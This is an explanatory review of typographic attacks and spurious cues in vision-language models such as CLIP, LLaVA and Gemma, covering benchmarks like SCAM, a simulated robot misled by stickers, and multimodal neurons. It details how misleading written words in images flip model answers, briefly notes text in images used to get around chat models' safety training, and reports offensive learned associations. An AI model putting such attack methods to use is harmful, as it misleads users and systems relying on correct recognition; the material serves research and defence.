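# Spurious cues and typographic vulnerabilities in vision-language models

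## How does CLIP recognise an object, and what counts as a shortcut?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that relates images to text. One of the best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the web, and it can sort new images into whatever categories a user writes down. Other groups have since trained many models in the same way, and the name CLIP now often refers to all of them.

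Like any image classifier, CLIP uses whatever in a picture helps match it to the right words. Often that is the object itself, but it can also be the object's usual surroundings, the sex of a person in the picture, or a word on a sign. Written words are easy to exploit. In a typographic attack, someone places a misleading word in an image to change how the model classifies it. For example, CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

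### Spurious cues and shortcuts

Most image classifiers before CLIP were supervised, meaning they were trained on images labelled with a fixed set of classes, such as the thousand categories of the ImageNet dataset. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, but it does not specify which features of the image the model should use.

A *spurious cue* is a feature that goes with a label in the training data but does not make the label true. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails when the cue or the label appears without the other. The standard example is grass, which is a spurious cue for "cow". In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident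 labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal.

Beery and her co-authors also measured how much more often a classifier errs in new locations, using wildlife cameras fixed at 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained the classifier on pictures from ten of the locations. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from the same cameras and 41% of pictures from nine other cameras, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the rate was still more than twice as high in new locations. The scenery around the animal therefore explains only part of the difference. Lighting, for instance, also varies between cameras.

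*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but dropped to guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned position rather than shape. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot expose such a rule, because the cue still works there. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a larger dataset does not necessarily help either, since cows mostly stand on grass in large photo collections too. This concern applies to CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of images.

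A model has to detect grass to match an image to a caption such as "a cow in a meadow", so detecting it is not in itself a shortcut. The grass becomes a shortcut when it determines whether the model classifies the animal as a cow.

### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. The text is whatever accompanied each image, not a class chosen by an annotator. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) notes that the dataset is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often an object appears with a given background, which they could do with a public labelled dataset.

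CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. These vectors are called *embeddings*. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them. CLIP uses this cosine to measure how well an image and a text match. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

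During training, the encoders process a batch of $N$ = 32,768 pairs at a time. The task is to find, for each image, its own caption among all the captions in the batch, and for each caption its own image. The *contrastive loss* measures how badly the encoders do this:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\beta\, v_i\cdot u_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, v_i\cdot u_k}}+\log\frac{e^{\beta\, v_i\cdot u_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, v_k\cdot u_i}}\right]$$

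Here $v_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $u_i$ the embedding of its caption. The index $k$ runs over the whole batch. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, and the second is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$. Each logarithm is zero when the correct match has a probability of 1, and strongly negative when that probability is tiny. The minus sign gives a quantity that training minimises. The scale $\beta$ is the inverse of the *temperature*, and it sets how sharply the probabilities respond to differences between cosines. Training adjusts $\beta$ along with the encoders, and OpenAI capped it at 100.

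The loss depends only on differences between cosines, so adding the same amount to every cosine in the batch would leave both fractions unchanged. At a scale of 100, these differences can be small. The correct caption already receives a probability of one half if its cosine exceeds that of each of its 32,767 rivals by 0.104. Training therefore does little to push matching pairs close to a cosine of 1. Images and texts settle in separate regions of the embedding space, which is known as the modality gap. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) connects this uneven geometry with CLIP's continuing sensitivity to contextual cues.

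### Classifying with written labels

Once trained, CLIP can classify images without any further training on the task, which is why researchers call the procedure *zero-shot classification*. The user writes a list of labels and puts each into a sentence such as "A photo of a clock." The text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding $t_c$, one for each label $c$, and the image encoder turns the picture into an embedding $v$. The model then computes the cosine between the picture and every label, multiplies it by the scale and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

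$$p(c) = \frac{e^{\beta\, v\cdot t_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, v\cdot t_{c'}}}$$

The sum runs over all labels $c'$ on the list, and the label with the highest probability is the answer.

Suppose CLIP has to label a photograph of a clock as either "clock" or "taxi", and the cosines are multiplied by 100. The cosines in this example are invented, but their size is realistic. If the picture has a cosine of 0.27 with "clock" and 0.23 with "taxi", the gap of 0.04 becomes 4 after scaling. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6, "clock" gets a probability of 54.6/55.6, or 98%. Now someone writes "taxi" on a piece of paper and sticks it beside the clock, which raises the cosine with "taxi" to 0.29 and leaves the other at 0.27. The gap is now 0.02 in favour of "taxi", or 2 after scaling. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, the model answers "taxi" with a probability of 7.4/8.4, or 88%.

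The picture's similarity to "clock" has not changed. Its similarity to "taxi" rose by 0.06, which reversed the answer, and any rise above 0.04 would have been enough. The original 98% came largely from the scale, so it did not indicate a safe margin. With $\beta = 1$, the same cosines would have given "clock" only 51%, though "clock" would still have won. The scale changes how confident the output looks but not the answer, which depends on the order of the cosines. The list of labels also matters, because the written word could not have produced the answer "taxi" if the user had not included "taxi" in the list.

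### Inside the image encoder

The image encoder in most CLIP models is a *vision transformer*, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into square patches and converts each patch into a vector, adding information about the patch's position. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into patches 14 pixels wide yields 256 patches. The encoder adds one more vector to the sequence, the *class token*, which corresponds to no part of the image and collects information about the whole.

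The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each with several parallel *attention heads*. For every vector in the sequence, a head computes how much information to draw from each of the others, then mixes it in those proportions. A small network then processes each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the class token accumulates information layer by layer. The "Large" version has 24 layers with 16 heads each.

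After the last layer, CLIP keeps only the class token and projects it into the space that images and texts share. The model then compares this single vector with the labels. The clock, the wall behind it and the word on the paper all contribute to the vector, and the zero-shot procedure does not distinguish the object's contribution from incidental ones.

### From CLIP to chat models

A *multimodal chat model* is a language model that takes image input, usually through a vision encoder, and answers in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and much-copied example. LLaVA uses the vectors that CLIP's image encoder produces for individual patches, not just the one for the class token. A trainable matrix converts each of these into a vector the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model, Vicuna, then processes the converted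 vectors together with the user's question and generates an answer.

Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written these examples from captions and lists of object positions. The CLIP encoder stayed fixed throughout, so the language model received only the visual information that CLIP had learned to preserve from its training on captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with a list of labels, whereas the chat model generates its answer with a language model, which is also influenced by what it has learned about likely answers. Shortcuts in CLIP may therefore take a different form in a chat model.

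*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of such systems, treats LLaVA as the minimal template, and later models change the components more than the overall design. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches, averages neighbouring patch vectors until 256 remain, and projects these into the language model. Its encoder is SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP that was also trained on images and captions. The choice of encoder matters because it determines what visual information reaches the language model. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 chat models from 70 encoders and three language models to test ways of predicting which encoders work well. An encoder tended to do well if the images it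 placed close together had captions that the language model also placed close together.

Some recent chat models, among them Gemma 4 12B, have no separate vision encoder and feed image patches almost directly to the language model. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small models with and without a fixed encoder from SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP. When they shuffled the patches of each image, the two designs predicted the accompanying text about equally well on five of six image types. The encoder's advantage came from helping the models use the arrangement of the patches, above all for reading. When the models predicted digits in answers about documents, seeing the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder but by only 2 to 3 points without it. Large public models without an encoder learn to use the arrangement during their own training.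 A chat model built on a pretrained encoder gets much of its reading ability from that encoder, and perhaps some of the encoder's susceptibility to written words.

### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is a poor instrument for finding shortcuts, because the cases in which a cue misleads are usually rare. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore divided their test images into *groups*, one for every combination of class and spurious cue. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the class is hair colour (blond or dark) and the cue is sex, which makes four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over all groups:

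$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{y,\,a}\ P(\text{prediction} = y \mid \text{class } y,\ \text{cue } a)$$

Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images in CelebA, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. The supervised classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on its worst group. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. Accuracy on the training images was close to perfect in every group of both datasets, so the classifiers had fitted the rare cases without learning a rule that carried over to new images.

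The measure covers only the cues that somebody thought of and annotated. A low value can also have causes other than a shortcut, such as one group's pictures being harder to recognise. The measure is therefore most informative when the groups differ in little except the cue.

### Two hypotheses

CLIP's training could affect shortcuts in two ways, and both may be at work.

One hypothesis is that varied captions break the correlations found in labelled datasets. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* gives a simple reason to expect this, which is that a model has no opportunity to learn the quirks of a dataset it never trained on. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, add a mathematical argument. In their model, cows vary widely in appearance while grass always looks much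 the same, so a supervised classifier relies on grass as the steadier signal. Contrastive training also requires telling one cow picture from another, and the grass doesn't help with that.

Their result can be put in numbers. Let $z_{core}$ describe the animal's appearance, with mean $+1$ for cows, mean $-1$ for the other class and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $z_{spu}$ be close to $+1$ on grass and to $-1$ elsewhere, and let the background agree with the class in a share $p$ of the training images. After contrastive training, the image's score for "cow" is proportional to

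$$(1+\sigma^2)\, z_{core} + (2p-1)\, z_{spu}$$

and a positive score means "cow". The more cows vary, the more their appearance counts. With $\sigma = 1$ and $p$ close to 1, appearance has a weight of 2 and grass a weight of 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the model recognises about 93% of cows on grass and 69% of cows elsewhere. So even in this favourable setting the cue loses influence without disappearing. The theory also assumes simplified, linear encoders and captions that mention the relevant details. If the captions are no more than class labels, Xue and colleagues show, the gain vanishes.

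*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) provides some experimental support from outside CLIP. It reports that adding language guidance to the training of an ordinary classifier improved results on Waterbirds and on a deliberately skewed version of CelebA. Researchers disagree about whether CLIP's own robustness comes from captions. An earlier study attributed it almost entirely to the diversity of the training images, and Xue and colleagues argued against that study.

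The other hypothesis is that the same training also brings in correlations. A footnote in the paper that introduced CLIP cautions that a zero-shot model can still exploit a spurious correlation if the web data and the test data share it. For example, cows stand on grass in both. Web captions may also create links that class labels do not, such as between a picture and the words printed in it. More scale may not be the remedy, given the conclusion of *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), an audit of 194 models.

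In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) compared zero-shot classification, which matches CLIP's image embeddings to written labels, with a conventional classifier trained on the embeddings. Zero-shot classification was less prone to the spurious correlations of particular datasets. But they also found that hundreds of the models' internal features influenced the answers for unexpected reasons, many of them connected with ambiguous words, compound nouns or text visible in the image.

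If varied captions break old correlations, zero-shot CLIP should lose less accuracy on its worst groups than a supervised classifier with the same average accuracy. If web captions introduce new ones, CLIP should also fail on images that the supervised classifier gets right, such as a photo of a clock with the word "taxi" beside it.

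## How often does written text override the object in the picture?

A misleading word next to an object often changes CLIP's answer, but models differ widely in how often this happens. In a test of 99 image encoders on photographs of everyday objects, a handwritten note with the wrong word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The worst-affected encoder lost 67 points, while some lost nothing. Multimodal chat models also range from nearly immune to badly affected.

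### The first demonstrations

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP at OpenAI, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read. He suggested testing whether written words could mislead it, and Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They put handwritten labels with wrong names on common items. CLIP classified an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod with near certainty. OpenAI pointed out that anyone with a pen and paper could carry out such an attack.

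Text can mislead a model without naming a class. Goh and colleagues found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to writing associated with it. One unit responded to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Printing dollar signs over a picture of a dog led CLIP to classify the dog as a piggy bank.

Goh and colleagues printed short texts over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, in the same eight places each time, which changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" changed the model's answer to "waste container" for 95.4% of the pictures, and "shark" changed it to "great white shark" for 62.2%. "Meow" produced the answer "Siamese cat" for 46.5%, and dollar signs produced "piggy bank" for 36.4%. Without any added text, the model classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly. The researchers had searched for texts that worked well, so these rates don't show how strong the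 effect usually is. The rates also come from a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features, without the text encoder.

Like other spurious cues, visible writing raises accuracy when it agrees with the object and lowers it when it does not. In the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, described an experiment by Stanislav Fort in which CLIP correctly classified 87.37% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. When Fort added a label with the right word to every picture, CLIP made no mistakes.

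### Photographs with handwritten notes

A word printed eight times over an image is a crude imitation of a label in a real scene. By 2023, three groups had assembled photographs with real labels, but their collections were small or repetitive. Ilharco and colleagues used 110 images to test PAINT, a method of retraining CLIP. Materzyńska and colleagues made 180 images of 20 objects with eight attack words. Azuma and Matsui's RTA-100 has 1,000 images but only 100 objects and 100 words.

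*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more varied set of 1,162 photographs, with 660 object labels and 206 attack words. Nine people took the pictures with nine phones, in homes, shops and streets. Each picture shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase on it. Some are ordinary words, such as "lemon", and others would matter to a self-driving car, such as "pedestrian" or "no left turn".

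Every photograph has two edited copies. For the clean copy, the researchers painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. For the digital copy, they put the word back in a computer font, in the colour of the original ink. The object, lighting and background are the same in all three versions, so if accuracy is lower on the original than on the clean copy, the writing must be responsible.

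An encoder classifies each picture as one of two labels, the object or the attack word. Westerhoff and colleagues put each label into 32 sentences, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a drawing of a clock", and compared the picture with the average embedding of each label's sentences. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so an encoder that scores below 50% picks the written word more often than the object.

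This format makes attacks easier than many real applications do, because the attack word is always on the list of labels. It also makes objects easier to identify, because the encoder chooses between only two labels. An accuracy of 99% on the clean copies therefore does not mean that an encoder could name 660 kinds of object unaided.

The following table gives the accuracy of some of the 99 encoders and 12 chat models. In the encoders' names, B and L stand for Base and Large, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

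| Model | Type | Clean copy (%) | Handwritten word (%) | Digital word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | encoder | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B | encoder | 99.1 | 62.5 | 48.2 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | encoder | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16, 384 pixels | encoder | 99.7 | 87.3 | 81.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | chat model | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | chat model | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
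| LLaVA-1.6 34B | chat model | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | chat model | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | chat model | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | chat model | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | chat model | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

The encoders lost an average of 26 points with handwriting and 36 points with digital text. The two kinds of writing mostly mislead an encoder on the same pictures. Among encoders that got more than 90% of the clean copies right, handwriting misled the average encoder on about 359 photographs, and digital text also misled it on 341 of these. Digital text is therefore a reasonable substitute for handwriting in research on encoders, although it exaggerates the effect somewhat.

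The older collections give similar results. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 40.0% on the PAINT photographs and 36.9% on RTA-100, so its low score on SCAM does not depend on that dataset's particular objects and words.

### Why some encoders resist

The number of parameters in an encoder had no noticeable relation to how much accuracy it lost. The training data mattered much more. Thirteen of the 99 encoders had processed at most 128 million image-text pairs during training, and the handwritten notes changed their accuracy by less than two points in either direction. They were also the worst at recognising the objects, scoring 73% to 91% on the clean copies. The notes probably had little effect because these encoders could barely recognise text. Including them also lowers the average loss. Encoders with more than 90% on the clean copies scored 69% on the handwritten ones, a loss of about 30 points.

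The OpenCLIP project, which trains open versions of CLIP, allows a more controlled comparison of ten ViT-B/16 encoders trained on different datasets. All ten got more than 97% of the clean copies right, but their accuracy ranged from 68% to 92% on the copies with handwritten notes. The amount of training explains part of this range. The three encoders with the lowest scores, all between 68% and 70%, had processed at least ten times as many image-text pairs as the other seven.

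The other seven had each processed about a billion pairs, yet their scores spanned 21 points. The encoder trained on CommonPool, a large collection of image-text pairs from the web, scored 88.7%. Keeping only the pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rated as close matches lowered the score to 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues infer that this kind of filtering passes on the older model's weakness. It may do so by favouring pictures that contain the words of their own captions. Selecting captions related to ImageNet classes did not lower the score, and the resulting encoder scored 91.8%, the highest of the ten.

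Patch width seems to matter too. OpenAI's Base encoder scored 60.8% with 32-pixel patches and 39.7% with 16-pixel patches. The LAION-2B versions of the same two encoders scored 74.7% and 69.2%. Smaller patches may preserve more of the letters' shapes, which would make the writing easier to read. But patch width cannot be the only factor, because the largest LAION-2B encoder has 14-pixel patches and still scored 70.9%. Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture.

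All eleven SigLIP encoders trained on the WebLI dataset scored between 81% and 90%. They differ from OpenAI's encoders in both loss function and training data, so we can't tell from these scores which one protects them. OpenAI believed that typographic attacks were new with CLIP, and the results for the least-trained encoders fit that view, but SCAM does not test it directly because the benchmark includes no ordinary supervised classifier.

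### Chat models are not simply as weak as their encoders

Westerhoff and colleagues asked the chat models which entity the image depicts and gave the object and the attack word as options (a) and (b). The LLaVA models all use the 336-pixel version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder. On its own, this encoder scored 33.9% on the handwritten notes. LLaVA-1.6 scored 58.4% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one. The encoder's output must therefore contain more information about the object than CLIP's classification shows. LLaVA also has more information to use, because it receives a vector for every image patch, while CLIP compares a single vector with the labels.

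Larger language models generally did better, though not in every case. Gemma 3 scored 58.1% with 4 billion parameters, 52.0% with 12 billion and 81.7% with 27 billion. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion, reached only 71.0%. LLaVA models with larger language models are also better at reading. Their accuracy on TextVQA, a test of questions about text in photographs, rises from 63.8% with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna to 69.3% with the 34-billion-parameter model. A model can therefore become better at reading a note and less likely to mistake its text for the object. In an earlier study, Kimura and colleagues found instead that models better at reading were more susceptible, but the text in their images was instructions meant to replace the user's task. Other researchers have used text in images to get around chat models' safety training, which is a separate problem from misidentifying an object.

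Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the weaker chat models inherit their susceptibility from the encoder. This is plausible for LLaVA but less so for Gemma 3, which uses a SigLIP encoder. SigLIP encoders trained on WebLI scored above 80% on their own, yet the two smaller Gemma models stayed below 60%. The researchers tested their idea directly by training LLaVA-1.5 with a more robust encoder, which scored 74.8% on its own, compared with 33.9% for the original encoder. The resulting chat model scored 45.5% on the handwritten notes, compared with 54.7% for the original chat model. It also did worse on the clean copies (89.7% against 97.2%), so the new combination may have been poorly tuned. The experiment used one small language model and did not adjust the training settings, but it shows that a robust encoder does not automatically produce a robust chat model.

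Replacing handwriting with digital text changes the results more for chat models than for encoders. Handwriting misled the average chat model in about 325 photographs, but the digital version misled it in only 201 of these.

In SCAM, the attack word is unrelated to the object, which may make it easier for a capable chat model to ignore. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested four more chat models on SCAM and on a collection in which a vision-language model wrote misleading text to suit each picture. GPT-4.1-mini scored 99.1% on the handwritten SCAM notes but 54.8% on the tailored texts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 89.7% to 17.1%, and InternVL3.5-8B from 78.7% to 4.5%. These differences overstate the effect of the wording, because the collections contain different pictures and questions, and the models would get some of them wrong without any added text. On a mixed sample that included both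 collections, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B averaged 88.9% on clean images and 57.1% on attacked ones. A model that scores well on SCAM may therefore still be misled by text that suits the picture and the question.

All these figures are for models released in 2025 or earlier. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on a related task. Each of the 300 images contains two texts in the same place, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people read both texts completely in 96.0% of the images. When the researchers explained the two layers, each of the six models read the outlined text in at least 94% of the images, but none read the shaded text in more than 1%.

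After the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which erased the competing outlines, the models read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of cases. Sharp lettering can therefore still keep a recent model from reporting something else that is plainly visible. Because the test has one text compete with another, it does not measure how often these models would mistake a written word for an object.

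### Is "iPod" really a wrong answer?

Shortly after the first demonstrations, Shah objected to the conclusion that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. The picture shows an apple and a piece of paper that reads "iPod", but the zero-shot procedure allows only one answer, so CLIP might represent both correctly and have no way to express it. A reader of his newsletter then pointed him to experiments in which more detailed labels greatly reduced the errors, and Shah took these as evidence that CLIP represents both.

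In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP classifies pictures more accurately when some labels mention the text printed on them. They used 500 ImageNet pictures, each with the name of a random wrong class printed on it. For a cat with the word "dog" on it, the first set of labels was "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog". The second set added "an image of a cat with the word dog written on top of it" and the same sentence about a dog. The second set improved accuracy by 30% for CLIP's Base version and 58% for its Large version.

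A simplified calculation shows why the longer labels help. Suppose that a label's score is the sum of the scores for the things it mentions. Let $o$ be the score for mentioning the cat in the picture, and $w$ the score for mentioning the written word "dog". With the short labels, the cat's lead over the dog is

$$s(\text{cat}) - s(\text{dog}) = o - w$$

so the answer is "dog" whenever $w$ is larger than $o$. Both of the longer labels mention the written word, and the lead becomes

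$$s(\text{cat with the word dog}) - s(\text{dog with the word dog}) = (o + w) - w = o$$

The written word now counts equally for both labels, so it no longer affects the choice between them. The model picks the right label as long as the cat contributes anything to the image's embedding.

The improvement is therefore good evidence that the written word does not erase the object from the embedding. It is weaker evidence that the encoder distinguishes the object from the writing, because a label that merely listed "cat" and "dog" would do just as well in the calculation. A stricter test would offer "a cat with the word dog written on it" against "a dog with the word cat written on it", but Cheng and colleagues did not include that pair in their labels. Their heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a score, do provide some evidence that the encoder makes this distinction.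 When a label referred to a word instead of an image, the marked area moved from the cat's face towards the printed text.

Longer labels also require the user to know the attack word in advance, and someone sorting photographs into "clock" and "taxi" does not normally know what is written in each one. The label "a photo of a taxi" is still false for a picture of a clock with a note that says "taxi". If the user wants to know what the object is, an answer based on the note is a shortcut, even if the embedding also contains the correct information.

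The objection also does not apply to the earlier results with a classifier trained on CLIP's image features. That classifier had learned the ImageNet classes from labelled pictures, so short or ambiguous sentences could not have caused its errors. Printing "trash" on a picture still led it to classify the picture as "waste container" 95.4% of the time, because the writing made the image features resemble those of an actual bin. Better labels can compensate for this in zero-shot classification, but they do not change the features.

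Prompt wording also affects how much printed text misleads chat models. Cheng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 1,570 images with questions about objects, colours, numbers and everyday knowledge. Printing a wrong answer on the image lowered overall accuracy by about 42 points. On the object questions alone, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 35.6%. When the prompt told the model to focus on visual features such as colours and shapes, the overall loss shrank to 31.6 points. When the model had to describe the image in detail and then use that description to answer, the loss was 18.2 points.

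A simple warning helped much less. Westerhoff and colleagues added a sentence to their prompt telling the chat models not to be fooled by typographic attacks, and the results hardly changed, possibly because a description puts the object into words before the model has to choose, whereas a warning adds no information about the picture. But even with the description, LLaVA-1.5 lost a substantial part of its accuracy, and the SCAM question had already asked explicitly for the entity in the image, so an ambiguous question can explain only some of the errors.

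### A robot that fetches the wrong thing

The tests described so far end with the model's answer. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied what happens when a household robot acts on a wrong answer. They worked entirely in simulation, where the robot had to find a requested object in a furnished home, pick it up and carry it to a given place.

According to Iranmanesh and Liu, the robot's original object detector is not susceptible to written words. They added CLIP because many robots that take instructions in everyday language rely on similar encoders. The detector still located the objects, but CLIP overrode its labels when the cosine similarity between a detected object and the requested name was above 0.28. In scenes without misleading text, the requested objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25.

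The attack was a sticker in the room with the name of the requested object on it. Such a sticker can score as high as the object itself. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because the robot would also overlook the real object.

Without a sticker, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks, and in another 49 it failed only when putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu limited the attack to these 59 tasks because in the others they could not have told the sticker's effect from the robot's usual failures. With the sticker, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks (68%). It took the sticker itself in 37 cases and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three, because the writing was visible in the background of the image that CLIP received.

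The 68% comes from only 5% of the tasks, using a classifier that the researchers added themselves and stickers that they placed where the robot would see them well, so it is not an estimate for household robots in general. In the 19 tasks where the attack failed, the sticker never scored above the threshold, which Iranmanesh and Liu attribute to unfavourable viewing angles and objects that blocked the view.

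The simulation also showed how a single error can persist. The robot recorded CLIP's labels in a three-dimensional map of the home and did not check them again before grasping an object. In several tasks, CLIP mistook the sticker for the requested object early on, and the robot explored elsewhere for several seconds before returning to pick it up. The robot delivered the wrong object to the correct location in seven of the ten tasks it had previously completed.

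## What inside CLIP reads the text?

In CLIP's image encoder, researchers have traced the response to written words to the units that Goh and colleagues found and to certain attention heads that carry information about the words into the vector CLIP uses for classification. The evidence for the heads is stronger, because switching them off makes typographic attacks fail much more often.

### Neurons for pictures and words

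Goh and colleagues studied units in versions of CLIP that OpenAI trained with a ResNet as the image encoder instead of a vision transformer. A ResNet is an older design that applies layer after layer of small filters, or convolutions, to the image. Each filter produces one number for every position in the image, and researchers call the filter a *neuron*. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* concentrates on the roughly 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a medium-sized version. The only layer after it is an attention layer that combines all positions into the image's embedding.

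Goh and colleagues used three methods to find out what a neuron responds to. In *feature visualisation*, a program adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise the neuron's output, which produces a picture of what the neuron responds to most strongly. The researchers also checked which photographs in a dataset, and which images of English words, produced the highest output. They then judged a sample of 50 neurons by eye. They could interpret 76%, while 18% responded to several unrelated things and 6% made no sense to them.

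One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character, and to the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues call such neurons *multimodal*, by analogy with cells in the human brain. A 2005 neuroscience study described one that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. By contrast, a neuron that Goh and colleagues showed from Inception v1, an earlier image classifier, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. They did not rule out that earlier models contain undiscovered multimodal neurons.

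The finance neuron responds to piggy banks and dollar signs, and also to words such as "price" and "cheap". Another neuron responds to waste containers, to the words "trash" and "garbage", and, for no obvious reason, to necklaces.

CLIP has no dedicated neuron for many of the things it recognises. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They believe a combination of neurons encodes this information. A catalogue of single neurons therefore covers only part of what the encoder represents.

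### Do these neurons cause typographic attacks?

Goh and colleagues found some of their attack text, including "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs, by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular pieces of text. They found other attack words, such as "shark" and "pizza", by automatically searching through short ImageNet class names.

The experiments showed that these texts change CLIP's answers, but the explanation that they do so by activating multimodal neurons is an inference. OpenAI described the piggy-bank attack as forcing the finance neuron to fire, but the experiment altered only the picture. Dollar signs printed across a photograph change the output of many neurons, and any of them could cause the wrong answer. Goh and colleagues did not report a direct test, which would leave the dollar signs in the picture, hold the finance neuron at its value for the original photograph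 and check whether CLIP still answers "piggy bank".

Two of their other results make the inference plausible. In a study of emotion words, they raised the output of single neurons while CLIP processed a blank image, and the image then matched the corresponding emotion word better. This shows that neurons in this layer can influence how well an image matches a text. The researchers also built a classifier that used an average of only three neurons per ImageNet class. The correct class was among its five best guesses for 56.4% of the images, so a few neurons can carry much of the evidence for a class.

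Goh and colleagues also stated that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons, but their evidence doesn't establish this. A model could represent a written word through a combination of neurons, as CLIP appears to do with San Francisco, and be just as easy to mislead.

### Offensive associations

Some of the neurons also link concepts that should not be associated. One neuron for the Middle East also responds to terrorism, and a neuron for immigration responds to Latin America. Another responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

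Such links appear in the encoder's output vectors as well as in single neurons. Goh and colleagues computed a vector for each of many printed words by running an image of the word through the encoder. They then subtracted the average vector for 10,000 English words to remove whatever all images of black text on a white background have in common. Among words that do not contain "terror", the closest to "terrorist" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

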